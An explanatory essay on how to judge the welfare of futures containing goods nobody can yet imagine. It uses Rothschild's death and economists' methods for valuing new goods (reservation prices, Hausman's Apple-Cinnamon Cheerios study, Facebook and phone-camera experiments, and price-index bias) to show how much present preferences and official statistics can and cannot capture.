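# Judging whether transformed futures serve people when their goods cannot yet be imagined

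## What it means to judge a future whose goods nobody can yet describe

Judging a possible future means saying how good it would be for the people living in it, and whether another future would be better. Governments make such judgements when they plan decades ahead. Economists make similar judgements about the past when they compare living standards across centuries, and an AI system that has learned what people value would face the same task if asked to rank long-term plans. These judgements usually start from present preferences, meaning what people alive now want, given their current knowledge, tastes and concepts. Present preferences are a good enough guide to familiar things, but they give little guidance about goods that nobody has tried, and perhaps none about goods that nobody has thought of.

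The past offers test cases, because many goods that earlier people could not imagine have since arrived. Economists often cite the death of Nathan Mayer Rothschild, who founded the London branch of his family's bank and whose fortune came to about 0.6 percent of British national income by the end of his life. He died of an infected abscess in Frankfurt on 28 July 1836, aged 58. John Kay (2014) points out in *Hard work and talent combine for sporting and business success* that Rothschild had the best medical attention available in Europe, and that an antibiotic costing a few cents could now cure the illness. Philip Trammell and Charles Jones (2026) use the same death in *When GDP Misleads* to motivate their work on living standards. James Pethokoukis, in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, quotes their higher estimate of about $10 for the cure.

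Kay opened his discussion of a fall in eurozone inflation to 0.3 percent with a *Forbes* list that ranked Rothschild the second richest person who ever lived, after adjusting for inflation. Kay doubts that the adjustment means much, because Rothschild never made a telephone call, used electric light or heard recorded music, and no sum of money in 1836 would have changed that. His early death was not unusual for a rich man either. *A Century of Super–Rich Longevity*, which follows people on twentieth-century lists of the rich, finds that early in the century the very wealthy could expect 1.9 fewer years of life at age 40 than other people, though later they could expect 7.5 more. The study attributes part of the early gap to bad city air, so its figures don't isolate the effect of medicine, but they are consistent with a fortune buying little extra life.

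### What Rothschild could have said

Suppose someone had asked Rothschild in the spring of 1836 to compare his life with an ordinary one two centuries later, a life with antibiotics, recorded music and web search.

Rothschild could have said a great deal about antibiotics if the question had been put in terms he understood. Nobody had yet established that microbes cause infections like his, so "a drug that kills bacteria" would have meant little to him, but he would have understood "a pill that stops an abscess from killing you". DeLong (2022), in *How Much Wealthier Are We Today þan Our Counterparts of the Past*, reckons that Rothschild would have given up nearly all his wealth for one course of the drug, in order to see his grandchildren grow. His aged mother, Gutle, also wanted more life. Weintraub (2003), in *Investing in a Bride*, tells how a doctor apologised that he could not make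 her younger, and she answered that she wanted to become older.

Recorded music would have been harder. Rothschild could have pictured an orchestra playing in an empty room, and his family already hired the best orchestras for its parties. But he could not have known how it feels to be able to hear any piece at any hour for a lifetime. According to Weintraub, he once jangled the coins in his pocket and told a daughter's music master, "That's my music." The remark suggests he cared little for music, but a quip is weak evidence that he would not have enjoyed recordings.

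Rothschild could have understood only part of the value of web search. He understood why early news was valuable, since the family's couriers told him of the 1830 revolution in Paris before foreign governments knew of it. A faster courier would have made sense to him. But web search also lets people type a half-formed question into a machine and get back pages by strangers who never knew that anyone would ask. That depends on computers, networks and automatic indexing, and he would have needed several new concepts before he could form an opinion about it.

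A good may be hard to evaluate because it lacks a price, because it is untried, or because it is unconceived. People can describe an untried good but have not experienced it, while for an unconceived good they lack even the concepts. Missing prices trouble economists even when the good is familiar. A new good has no price in the earlier period of a comparison, because it was not available then, and web search is free to its users today. *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2018) argues that national accounts measure the benefits of such free goods badly, and derives terms for the missing contribution. When a good already has users, a researcher can watch what they do or ask what they would give up for it. If the good is untried, the researcher can still ask, but respondents can only guess about an experience they have never had. If it is unconceived,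 the question would make sense to nobody.

These labels describe how a good relates to the people judging it at a certain date. People in 1836 lacked the concepts to understand the chemistry of antibiotics, but they could easily have understood them as a cure, and today antibiotics are a routine purchase. Concepts can also change what people want to buy. *Science, Health, and Household Technology* (Mokyr and Stein, 1996) studies how consumer demand was affected by the Pasteur revolution, the scientific shift that traced infectious disease to microbes.

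### Old ends and new ends

Many goods that nobody could imagine turn out to serve purposes that people already had. Whether a new good serves an existing purpose is a separate question from whether enough of the old goods could have done the same job. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell gives the example of a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which offers nothing that a shopper could not have had the year before by buying two loaves. He contrasts it with products that widen what the economist William Nordhaus called the range of "service characteristics". An antibiotic is one of these, since no number of horses or gold plates cures an infection. Such products suggest that any fixed set of goods has a utility ceiling, a highest level of well-being that people can reach with unlimited amounts of those goods.

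The other question is whether anybody already wanted what the new good does. People plainly did in the case of the antibiotic, which is why we can judge it so well by Rothschild's preferences even though he knew nothing about bacteria. Present preferences can apply to a good nobody has conceived of yet, because people can already want its effects.

This approach fails when a good brings a new end with it. A listener today might spend years comparing recordings of one symphony under conductors who died before she was born. Hardly anyone in 1836 can have wanted to do that. Her end is an old one if we describe it as enjoying music, and almost any new end will look old if described that loosely, since people have always wanted happiness, knowledge and company. But such a loose description helps an evaluator very little. Rothschild could not have used it to judge whether a world full of recordings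 supplies more enjoyment than a world full of live orchestras, which is what he needed to know.

### Preference, utility and welfare

Two terms from economics make the difficulty more exact. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, and utility is a number that records the ranking. An economist gives each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. In this basic sense, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged, so a claim that someone is "twice as well off" needs further assumptions.

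Every such ranking has a domain, the set of outcomes that the person can compare. Rothschild's domain included horses, mansions, physicians and a longer life. A life with web search was outside his ranking, not at the bottom of it, so an evaluator who gives it a value of zero adds an assumption that Rothschild's preferences do not support.

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. Economists commonly treat more utility as more welfare, although people sometimes want things that do them no good because they don't know better. DeLong calls the psychology behind this practice inadequate and false, but says that economists, himself included, knowingly use it anyway. He also points out that Rothschild's great wealth bought obedience and attention as well as goods, and that for many rich people this is the main attraction of wealth. One person's power to command requires others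 to obey, so if that power is what matters about wealth, a whole society can never grow wealthier.

Trammell compares people of equal rank. Trammell imagines giving everyone in the old society more of the old goods in the same proportion, so that nobody enjoys the feeling of being on top, and then asks whether a middling member of that society does better than a middling person today. Trammell's intuition favours the person today. By this standard Rothschild is a slightly muddled example, because he had both the old goods and the top place, and someone who prefers his life in 1836 could be valuing either. To isolate the goods, we should compare an ordinary Londoner of his time, supplied with as much as he liked of everything then on sale, with an ordinary Londoner now.

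Outcome evaluation ranks possible futures by how good they are, rather than ranking the actions or procedures that lead to them, so a fair vote can still produce a future that ranks low. In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. In a common version, engineers show people pairs of options, record which one they pick, and adjust a model until its scores predict the picks. The model can then score options that no one has rated, including very strange ones, even if nobody has preferences that would support the score.

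### The evaluator's dilemma

Let *K*(F) be the value of everything in a future F that people today can recognise and rank, and *N*(F) the value of everything else in it. F is better than another future G when *K*(F) + *N*(F) is greater than *K*(G) + *N*(G). Adding the two values is a simplification, since a new good can change what the old ones are worth, but it is enough to show the problem. The evaluator has to compare these sums while knowing something about *K* and almost nothing about *N*.

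One response is to leave *N* out, which biases every comparison towards the future that most resembles the present, even though it looks cautious. Kay remarks that the postilions, gold plate and mansions Rothschild bought might now be too expensive even for him. An evaluator in 1836 who shared Rothschild's tastes and counted only what he then bought could have judged our world a decline.

The opposite response is to credit the unknown goods generously, on the ground that past generations always underestimated them. But then *N* can outweigh anything. If the inhabitants of some strange future have lost their friendships, their privacy and any way of leaving, its defender can reply that they have compensations we are too primitive to appreciate. That may be true, but the same reply could be used to defend any future, so it gives no reason to prefer this one. It also assumes that *N* is positive.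 Unconceived harms are as possible as unconceived goods, and we can't tell from a future's strangeness which it contains more of.

An evaluator can partly get around this problem by looking at old ends, the purposes that people today already recognise. If a transformed future is good for people, some of its new goods will probably serve those ends, so the evaluator can ask for evidence on whether the inhabitants live longer, suffer less pain, and can refuse what somebody offers them. Antibiotics would have passed such a test in 1836. But the test would have missed what the listener gained from her recordings, and it will likewise undervalue futures whose main attractions are new ends. This is a real drawback, though a smaller one than that of accepting every future someone calls wonderful.

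### Two ways of deferring to later people

Even if people today cannot judge the unknown part, later people might. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what it would mean to defer to them. In his deliberately extreme example, perhaps ten million digital minds, each filling a fifty-floor building of computers, spend a thousand years trying to understand the world. They would clearly end up knowing more than we do.

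Under what Carlsmith calls concrete deference, later minds answer our questions better than we can. They know which drugs work against cancer and how a minimum wage affects unemployment. They may also know the right theory of population ethics, which asks how to value lives that might or might not come to exist. We lack these answers, but we know what sort of thing an answer would be. Under sublime deference, later minds think in terms we do not have, and we are roughly like a mouse next to Einstein. They have added concepts, as we have added electrons and galaxies to what cavemen knew, and they have dropped others. For example, a person in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected exorcism by now, but we have no better technique to offer and can only explain what we believe instead.

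Carlsmith thinks a sensible attitude combines trust in what we know with openness to having our concepts replaced. Present people know a good deal, and many of their concepts have lasted. We still talk about rocks, for example, even though physics has explained them in terms of particles. Treating everything we think as provisional would throw away real knowledge, however humble it sounds. But he suspects that on subjects where we are still confused, such as consciousness and population ethics, later people will replace many of our questions rather than answer them. He has no method for telling in advance which concepts will last, and it is hard to see how anyone could have one.

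Rothschild's illness illustrates both kinds. He asked whether he could be made well, and that question still made sense when later medicine answered it. A physician of the period who asked for a better way to apply leeches would have received no answer in those terms. Present people can partly check the claims that come from concrete deference, because they know what they were asking for. Sublime deference gives an evaluator a reason to leave room for *N*, but doesn't indicate how much room to leave or which future deserves it.

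### The choices, in order

An evaluator has to start with a measure, such as income adjusted by a price index (which tracks the cost of living), the amount people would pay to keep a good, or some assessment of the worth of a whole life. Each leaves something out, sometimes for practical reasons. DeLong recounts that Simon Kuznets, working on national income in the 1930s, excluded the gap between what goods are worth to their users and what they sell for, because he needed a figure he could calculate in his office in time for it to be useful.

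The next choice is whose standpoint to judge from. Rothschild in 1836 and a person who grew up with recordings may disagree about what recordings are worth, and each judges by his own tastes. Asking Rothschild to try recordings first does not settle the disagreement if the trial is a transformative experience, one that teaches him what he could not have known beforehand and changes what he wants.

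After choosing which preferences to judge a future by, we still have to work out what the available evidence can show about them. An AI system trained on Rothschild's account books would have found that he paid for good doctors and presumably wanted to live. He had no opinion of web search, so more records from 1836 would not have revealed one.

When evaluators can no longer infer an answer, they must either decide anyway or delegate the judgement to a later or better-informed person, perhaps through a chain of such people. Delegation only works if the later judges are still free to decide differently, so people today have a reason to avoid lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions can no longer be changed. Delegation also doesn't help with decisions that cannot wait. People in 1836 could leave the worth of recorded music for Rothschild's great-grandchildren to judge, but they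 had to decide whether to spend money on medical research without knowing what an antibiotic was.

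## Putting a value on a new good once people have used it

Economists usually face an easier version of the evaluator's problem. By the time they value a new good, people have bought it and shops have recorded the quantities and prices. But economists still lack a price for the period before the good went on sale, which they need to work out how much its arrival lowered the cost of living.

### An absent good as one that costs too much

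John Hicks proposed a way round this in 1940. He gave the absent good its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy any of it. People would have bought none of the good at that price, just as they bought none when it was absent, so an economist can treat it as having been on sale all along but too expensive. Its arrival then counts as a price cut, from the reservation price to the price in the shops. Erwin Rothbarth worked out the mathematics a year later in a paper on wartime rationing, where the same method applies because an absent good is equivalent to a ration of zero. Diewert and Feenstra (2022) write in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* that the practical problem is how to estimate these reservation prices.

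The gain from the price cut is easiest to see for one buyer. Suppose a woman would pay up to $6 for her first jar of a new jam each month, $4 for a second and $3 for a third. At $3 a jar, she buys three and pays $9 for jam worth $13 to her. The $4 difference between what she would have paid and what she did pay is her consumer surplus. Her reservation price is just above $6. On a graph with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal axis, the surplus is the area under her demand curve and above the price she pays.

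Consumer surplus is only approximately right, because a price cut also makes people richer, and richer people may value jam differently. Economists have two more exact measures, each of which holds a person's well-being at a fixed level. The compensating variation is the income that someone could take from her after the jam appears, leaving her as well off as before. The equivalent variation is the extra income she would need without the jam to be as well off as she is with it. Let *e*(*p*, *u*) be the smallest income that gets her to well-being *u* when the new good costs *p* and other prices stay the same. Write *r* for the reservation price, *u*₀ for her well-being before the good arrives and *u*₁ for her well-being afterwards. Then

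compensating variation = *e*(*r*, *u*₀) − *e*(*p*, *u*₀)

equivalent variation = *e*(*r*, *u*₁) − *e*(*p*, *u*₁)

The compensating and equivalent variations are almost the same for jam but can differ greatly for medicine. Nobody can pay more than he has, so the compensating variation of a cure cannot exceed the patient's wealth. The equivalent variation has no such limit, and for some goods no finite sum would make up for going without them. Economists use these terms inconsistently. Diewert and Feenstra, for example, use "compensating variation" for the income that would make up for losing a good, which is the equivalent variation as defined above.

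### How much depends on the curve

To find the reservation price and the surplus, an economist needs the whole demand curve up to the price at which sales stop. Shops rarely charge close to that price, so the economist has to assume a shape for the upper part of the curve, and both estimates depend heavily on that assumption.

Suppose people spend $100 million a year on a product that costs $1, and a 1 percent price rise would cut sales by 2 percent, so the price elasticity of demand is 2. If the demand curve is a straight line, a 50 percent price rise, to $1.50, would end sales. The consumer surplus is then a triangle with a height of 50 cents and a base of 100 million units, or $25 million a year. In general, the surplus under a straight-line demand curve equals spending divided by twice the elasticity.

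Suppose instead that the elasticity stays at 2 however high the price goes. Sales at a price of *p* dollars are then 100 million divided by *p*², which never reaches zero, so the reservation price is infinite. The area under the curve is still finite and equals spending divided by the elasticity minus one. Here that is $100 million, four times the straight-line answer.

The two curves pass through the same point with the same slope, so sales records from weeks when the price was near $1 would fit both about equally well. Their estimates of surplus differ because of people who would keep buying at much higher prices. With constant elasticity, half of the surplus comes from prices above $2, and $10 million of it from prices above $10, where sales would have fallen to 1 percent of their present level. It is hard to see how anyone could know whether those buyers exist. Hausman (2003), in *Sources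 of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, therefore recommends the straight line as a deliberately low estimate that needs only a price, a quantity and an elasticity. Real demand curves usually flatten out as the price falls, so a straight line drawn through today's price and sales lies below the true curve.

Statistical agencies have to deal with thousands of new products at once, and for them Robert Feenstra derived a formula in 1994 that avoids reservation prices altogether. He assumed that one number, the elasticity of substitution *s*, describes how readily people switch between any two goods in a group when their relative prices change. Under that assumption, the share of spending that new goods capture is enough to show how attractive they are, and *s* converts the share into a change in the cost of living:

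price index = *P* × (λ₁ / λ₀)^(1/(*s* − 1))

Here *P* is an ordinary price index for the goods on sale in both periods, λ₁ is the share of later spending that goes to these goods, and λ₀ is the share of earlier spending that went to them. New goods reduce λ₁, which lowers the index, while goods that disappear reduce λ₀, which raises it.

If new goods take 10 percent of spending, no existing goods disappear and other prices don't change, the index is multiplied by 0.9^(1/(*s* − 1)). The table compares this with the surplus on $100 million of spending. It uses the same number for both kinds of elasticity, because they are nearly equal for a good that takes a small share of spending.

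| Elasticity | Surplus, straight line | Surplus, constant elasticity | Fall in price index when new goods take 10% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $42 million | $500 million | 41% |
| 2 | $25 million | $100 million | 10% |
| 3 | $17 million | $50 million | 5.1% |
| 5 | $10 million | $25 million | 2.6% |
| 10 | $5 million | $11 million | 1.2% |

At an elasticity of 5, the new goods are close substitutes for old ones, and people gain little from them. At 1.2, the same spending implies that the cost of living fell by two-fifths. As the elasticity approaches 1, the cost-of-living index approaches zero, which would mean no amount of money could replace the new goods. A small error in estimating the elasticity therefore hardly matters for breakfast foods with many rivals, but it can dominate the result when a good is really novel.

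Diewert and Feenstra tested how much the formula's assumption matters using three years of sales of 19 frozen orange juice products at one Chicago-area supermarket. Three of the products were missing in some months, so the data included products both appearing and disappearing. They compared the single-elasticity model with a more flexible one, in which each pair of juices could be close or distant substitutes. The estimated gain was about six times as large with the single-elasticity model. They calculated that the different shape of the demand curve should by itself make the gain no more than about twice as large. The rest of the gap arose because, in the flexible model, demand for the new juices was about three times as elastic at the prices people paid. They still think the simpler model is the practical choice for statistical agencies, since the flexible one is much harder to estimate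 on most data.

### The dispute over Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, made the best-known attempt to estimate such a curve for a single product, to measure how much consumers valued Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. General Mills launched the cereal in 1989, when it already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios, in an industry that introduced about 190 new brands from 1980 to 1992. If even this product turned out to be worth a lot to consumers, economists would have to take ordinary product variety more seriously.

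He used 137 weeks of supermarket checkout records from seven American metropolitan areas, starting in January 1990. In his model, households decide how much to spend on cereal, then how to divide that spending among adult, children's and family cereals, and then which brand to buy. He let any two of the nine family brands be close or distant substitutes, rather than assuming that Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios were as similar to Corn Flakes as to Honey-Nut Cheerios.

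The hard part was measuring how shoppers respond to price. If a shop charges more for a cereal because it has become popular, price and sales rise together, which hides how much the higher price puts shoppers off. Hausman needed price changes that came from costs. He had few weekly cost figures for individual brands, so he used each brand's price in other cities instead. He reasoned that if a brand's price rises in Boston and Chicago in the same week, the cause is probably a change in costs at the factory, since local promotions in the two cities should be unrelated.

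Hausman estimated an elasticity of about 2.2 and a reservation price, at which sales would fall to zero, of $7.14 a pound, roughly twice the average price of $3.48. The surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents for each American. Prices in the data never got near $7.14, so he also tried a straight-line demand curve from the observed price. It reached zero sales at between $5.55 and $5.94 and still gave a considerable surplus. When he fitted a single-elasticity model to the same data, the surplus was about three times as large, and he rejected it as unrealistic.

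Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the flexible treatment of brands but objected to the use of prices in other cities. A national advertising campaign, a fad or the gradual acceptance of a new brand can make a cereal more popular in Boston and Chicago at the same time, and shops in both cities may then raise its price. Prices in other cities would then reflect demand as well as costs. The analyst would see shoppers buying as much as ever at higher prices and conclude that they had no good substitute, so the estimated demand curve would be too steep and the estimated surplus too large. Hausman had also argued that shops set their prices in advance and do not react to demand week by week. Bresnahan thought this unlikely too, because shops can often anticipate a campaign.

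The two also disagreed about competition. Hausman pointed out that a firm with several brands can charge more for the old ones once it has a new one, because some of the customers who leave them will switch to the new brand. Allowing for this cut his estimate to $66.8 million. Bresnahan replied that the calculation held the prices of Kellogg and other rivals fixed, although a new competing brand would normally lead them to cut prices. Even within General Mills, the new brand could raise or lower the prices of the old ones, and in a simple case with two products and straight-line demand the effects cancel out exactly.

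Hausman returned to the matter in 2003, citing Bresnahan as one of those who thought many new products offer only trivial variety. He argued mainly from profits. A firm will launch a product only if it expects to earn back the fixed cost. To do that, it needs some buyers who are unwilling to switch to a rival, and those buyers also get consumer surplus. If the demand curve is a straight line and the cost per unit is constant, the surplus is exactly half of the firm's profit before fixed costs, so the expected surplus is at least half the fixed cost of the launch.

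This is a good reason to think that the surplus from new products is usually above zero, but it doesn't justify the figure of $78.1 million. By Hausman's account, a cereal launch cost $20 to $40 million in its first year, so the argument implies a surplus of at least perhaps $10 to $20 million for each year of launch spending, whereas the claimed surplus is $78.1 million every year. Successful brands have to do better than average because about half of the new cereals failed, but even doubling the minimum leaves it well below the claimed figure. The argument also fails if demand collapses as soon as the price rises slightly above that of an equivalent rival. Hausman thinks this is rare because brands matter to buyers, but it is what someone who calls Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios a "me, too" product has in mind. He also accepts that much of the firm's profit may be taken from other firms, in which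 case society need not gain from the launch.

The straight-line estimate is also open to Bresnahan's objection, because it relies on the same elasticity. If the true elasticity were 5 instead of 2.2, the straight-line surplus would fall by more than half. In Hausman's favour, the same technique had given elasticities of about 4 to 6 for brands of beer, so it doesn't always make customers look loyal. Economists are still looking for better ways to separate demand from supply. For example, *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (Borusyak, Caceres Bravo and Hull, 2025) uses outside shocks to supply and drops the common assumption that a product's characteristics are unrelated to unseen changes in demand. So even for a cereal with millions of buyers and a record of every purchase, economists are quite unsure how big the gain was, though they can be fairly sure it was positive.

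### Valuing a good by its characteristics

Hausman treated each cereal as a separate good. Kelvin Lancaster had suggested in the 1960s that people want goods for their characteristics, such as the speed of a car or the warmth of a coat. On this view, a new good is often a new combination of characteristics that people already buy. Nevo (2012), in *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, taught a related method alongside Hausman's that estimates how consumers choose among competing products.

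In a simple version, the value of a good to a shopper is

*b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + … − price

where each *z* is the amount of some characteristic and each *b* is what a unit of it is worth to her. An analyst estimates the *b*s from her choices among existing products. Suppose that laptop buyers turn out to pay $30 for each extra hour of battery life and $50 for each pound of weight saved. A new model that runs two hours longer and weighs a pound less should then be worth $110 more to them than the old one. The analyst can say so before anybody has bought it, which makes this the most forward-looking of the methods economists use.

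But it works only for characteristics that people already know and have paid for. If the new good has a characteristic that no earlier product had, then *z* is zero for every product in the records. Zero times any *b* is zero, so a value of $0 fits past choices as well as a value of $1,000 does, however many of those choices are recorded.

A characteristic can be familiar and still have no price. No product in 1836 reliably cured an abscess, so researchers studying what people then paid for medicines would have learned little about what a real cure was worth to Rothschild. For recorded music, they might have found only the price of hiring an orchestra.

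Hausman's objections to describing goods by their characteristics are more practical. He could not see how to do it for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, except perhaps by the volume of apples and cinnamon. When he tried to explain choices among French champagnes, he never found a statistical effect of the bubbles. The approach works better where buyers compare products on measured performance. Manuel Trajtenberg applied it to computerised tomography scanners, then a new class of medical equipment, and to later improvements in them.

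The logit, the standard statistical model behind such studies, can also overstate the benefit of a new good. Economists often illustrate this with a town where half the commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then repaints some of its buses blue, which changes nothing for anybody. The logit treats the blue bus as a new alternative, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option and estimates a gain in welfare. More elaborate models reduce this error. Hausman says the logit typically leads to a vast overestimate of the surplus from a new good.

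Statistical agencies often use a shortcut that relates a product's price to its characteristics. If computers with faster processors cost more, the agency treats the price difference as the value of the extra speed. Hausman objects that a price also reflects production costs and how much competition the seller faces, so the difference need not match what buyers think the speed is worth. He gives breast cancer treatment as a case where the shortcut would miss what matters. Many families would pay a great deal for better odds of survival, and it is hard to see how an agency would enter "fewer side effects" as a number.

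### Paying people to give something up

Many digital services have no price, so researchers cannot derive a demand curve from sales. They can instead offer users money to go without the service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this for Facebook and smartphone cameras in *GDP-B* (2025). GDP-B is their version of national income that adds the benefits of new and free goods.

To value Facebook, the researchers recruited 2,885 American adults in 2016 and 2017 who had used the site in the past year. Each person chose once between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. The researchers assigned the payment at random from twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. They said they would carry out the choice of one participant in every 200, and explained how they could check remotely whether that person had logged in. The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook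 for a month (95 percent confidence interval $32.53 to $54.47).

The camera experiment took place at a Dutch university in late 2017, with 213 students. Each named the smallest sum they would accept to give up their phone's cameras for a month. The researchers then drew a random price. If it was higher than the student's figure, the student received the drawn price and lost the cameras. Otherwise the student kept the cameras and received nothing. These rules give students a reason to answer honestly. If a student who would accept €60 asks for €100 and the draw is €80, she misses a payment she would have gladly taken. If she asks for €40 and the draw is €50, she gives up the cameras for less than they are worth to her. The outcome was binding for one student in fifty, and the researchers covered those students' lenses with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The median value was about €68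 a month, though the interval ran from €34 to €137. At the median, the cameras were worth more than €800 a year, while one phone maker in the Netherlands sold the component for €70.

These experiments measure the equivalent variation fairly directly, since they ask how much money would make up for going without the good. The median sum for Facebook is $506 a year, or $102 billion in total for its 202 million American users in 2017. This calculation doesn't need a reservation price. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also wanted to use Hicks's method to calculate the gain since 2003, the year before Facebook's launch, so they again faced the problem of estimating a reservation price from the demand curve. Using Hausman's finding that the reservation price is about twice the going price, they got $780 a year in 2003 dollars. A straight line through the experimental answers gave $2,152 without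 the lowest and highest payments, and $8,126 with them. These three reservation prices imply gains per user of roughly $250, $1,143 and $5,018 respectively. Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred the middle figure.

The median also doesn't show how much Facebook may be worth to the users who value it most. More than a fifth of users refused $1,000. If their refusals reflected Facebook's value to them, the average user wanted over $200 a month, nearly five times the median. Some may have refused because they distrusted the offer or disliked strangers checking on them, and the experiment cannot separate them from users who valued Facebook that much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose the more cautious median over a strict sum of everyone's losses.

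Real stakes address a common complaint about surveys, that people have little reason to answer hypothetical questions accurately. Someone who says she would want $500 to leave Facebook loses nothing if the true figure is $50. A one-in-200 chance of having to go through with it is a weak incentive, but it is better than none. The researchers still had to ask hypothetically about leaving Facebook for a year, because a user paid to leave for that long could easily open a new account. People wanted about ten times the monthly sum for a year instead of twelve, so the figure of $506 may be a little high.

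Collis and Brynjolfsson have since asked the same kind of question about generative AI. In *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025, they estimated its value at about $98 a month for each American user, or $97 billion for 2024 across some 82 million users. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated $172 billion a year by early 2026. The two figures do not really describe the same good, because the models improved so much in between and users were still finding out what to do with them. The early 2026 estimate measures what people would have wanted in exchange for giving up the tools of that time, so it provides little information about what later versions will be worth to people who have organised their work around them.

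### When everyone else has the good too

A person who gives up her phone's camera for a month still lives among people who assume she has one. In the Dutch experiment, 59 percent of the students owned no other camera. If phones had never had cameras, many of these students would have bought a separate one, so being without a phone camera would have mattered less to them. The experiment measures how much they lose by giving up the camera now, which is more than the camera added to the life they would have led without it.

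The gap is wider for goods that are useful because other people use them. Imagine a hundred students on a social network. Each would want $50 to leave while the other ninety-nine stay, because she would miss the invitations and the gossip. Adding up their answers gives $5,000. But if all of them left together, they would get invitations some other way, and each might lose only $5, or nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues specify that their figure is for Facebook as it was in 2017, including its members and their posts. It measures what one member would lose by leaving, so the sum over all members is not the value of having Facebook in the world.

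Every user of a product can want a large payment to leave it and still wish that it did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, the students wanted around $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on, but they were willing to pay to have everyone at their university stop, themselves included. The usual method would assign a large surplus to a product that its users would rather abolish. The students had plenty of experience of both products, so ignorance does not explain the difference between their answers. The two questions are about different outcomes, and someone comparing whole futures needs the answer to the one about everyone leaving.

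People can also be wrong about what a familiar good does for them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who stayed off reported slightly higher well-being, and afterwards they valued Facebook less than people who had kept using it. They may have learned that they needed it less than they thought, or just lost the habit. The value a user puts on Facebook therefore depends partly on how much she has used it lately, and it is not clear whether her judgement before or after the break deserves more trust.

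Researchers have to run experiments like these while there are users to ask. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot go back and value the arrival of radio or television, because nobody collected users' answers at the time. Every method described here needs people who have already used the good, or at least paid for its characteristics in some other form, and nobody has yet used the goods of the next century.

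## How much gain the official statistics miss

Hausman used 137 weeks of checkout records to value one cereal, and economists still argued about the answer. A statistical agency cannot do that for the thousands of products that appear and disappear every year, so it uses a simpler procedure that omits most of the gain from a new product's arrival. This matters because people who say that people were better off in one period than in another usually rely on official figures for real income.

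### How a new product enters a price index

To build a consumer price index, an agency sends collectors to the same shops each month to price the same products, then averages the price changes. This method can miss gains when a new product replaces an old one. Suppose a shop sells a hearing aid for $500, and in May it replaces it with a better one, also for $500, that buyers think is worth $300 more. The agency typically tracks the old aid's price up to May and the new aid's price from then on, and links the two series. Neither price changed, so the index stays flat, even though buyers of the new aid got $300 more value for the same money. The index misses this gain because the agency never compares the old aid with the new one.

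When a product has no predecessor, as with the first television, the agency adds it to the index at some point and tracks its price from then on. In Hicks's terms, the price has already fallen from the reservation price to the shop price, and the index misses that fall. If the agency adds the product late, the index also misses the price cuts that usually follow a launch. Hausman complained that the American consumer price index (CPI) did not include mobile phones until 1998, about fifteen years after they went on sale.

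Statisticians calculate real GDP, the usual measure of economic output, by dividing total spending in current dollars by a price index. If they overstate inflation by one percentage point a year, they understate real growth by about the same amount.

Official statistics can also miss gains from free goods. Hulten and Nakamura (2021), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, give the example of a free app that steers drivers away from traffic jams. Drivers arrive sooner and buy less petrol, but measured output falls because nobody pays for the app. Hulten and Nakamura therefore replace the usual utility function *U*(*Q*), where *Q* is output, with *U*[*c*(*Q*, *t*)]. The function *c* describes how well people turn goods into things they care about, which can improve over time *t* even if *Q* doesn't grow. They value this improvement in dollars, using versions of the compensating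 and equivalent variations, and add it to GDP. Their estimates suggest that this expanded GDP grew faster than the official measure over about three decades.

### Estimates of the missing gain

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), William Nordhaus avoided the linking problem for one service by pricing light itself instead of candles and lamps. He measured light in lumen-hours, a unit that applies equally to a fire and a fluorescent tube. Where he had no published figures, he burned firewood at home and sesame oil in an ancient lamp, and measured the light with a meter. He then calculated how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, which an old 100-watt bulb gives off in under an hour. That time fell from more than five hours in 1800 to less than half a second in 1992.

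Conventional price indexes suggest that light became three to five times more expensive over those two centuries, because they miss most of the shifts from one lighting technology to the next. Nordhaus calculated that they overstate the rise in its price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or about 3.6 percent a year.

Light is an extreme case. People spend only a small part of their income on it and value the first lamp in a room far more than the tenth, so a thousandfold error in its price does not mean they are a thousand times better off. When Nordhaus extended his reasoning to the whole economy, he had to guess how many other goods resembled light. By conventional measures, real wages had risen about 13-fold since 1800. His corrected figure was 40-fold on cautious assumptions and 190-fold on bolder ones. His method also depends on the fact that people already wanted light in 1800 and that a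 lumen-hour meant the same to them as it does to us. Nobody has found a comparable unit for what people get from web search.

In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of five economists that advised the US Senate, tried to estimate the error in the CPI across everything consumers buy. Large sums depended on the estimate, because the government raises pensions and tax thresholds in line with the index. The Commission concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.6 points to new products and better quality, and most of the rest to shoppers switching to whatever has become relatively cheap.

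The Commission arrived at the 0.6 points by going through 27 categories of spending, using published studies where it could and its own judgement elsewhere. It suggested, for example, that the variety of fruit and vegetables added over thirty years was worth about 20 percent of what people spent on them. That figure is a guess about what shoppers would say, though readers may find it reasonable.

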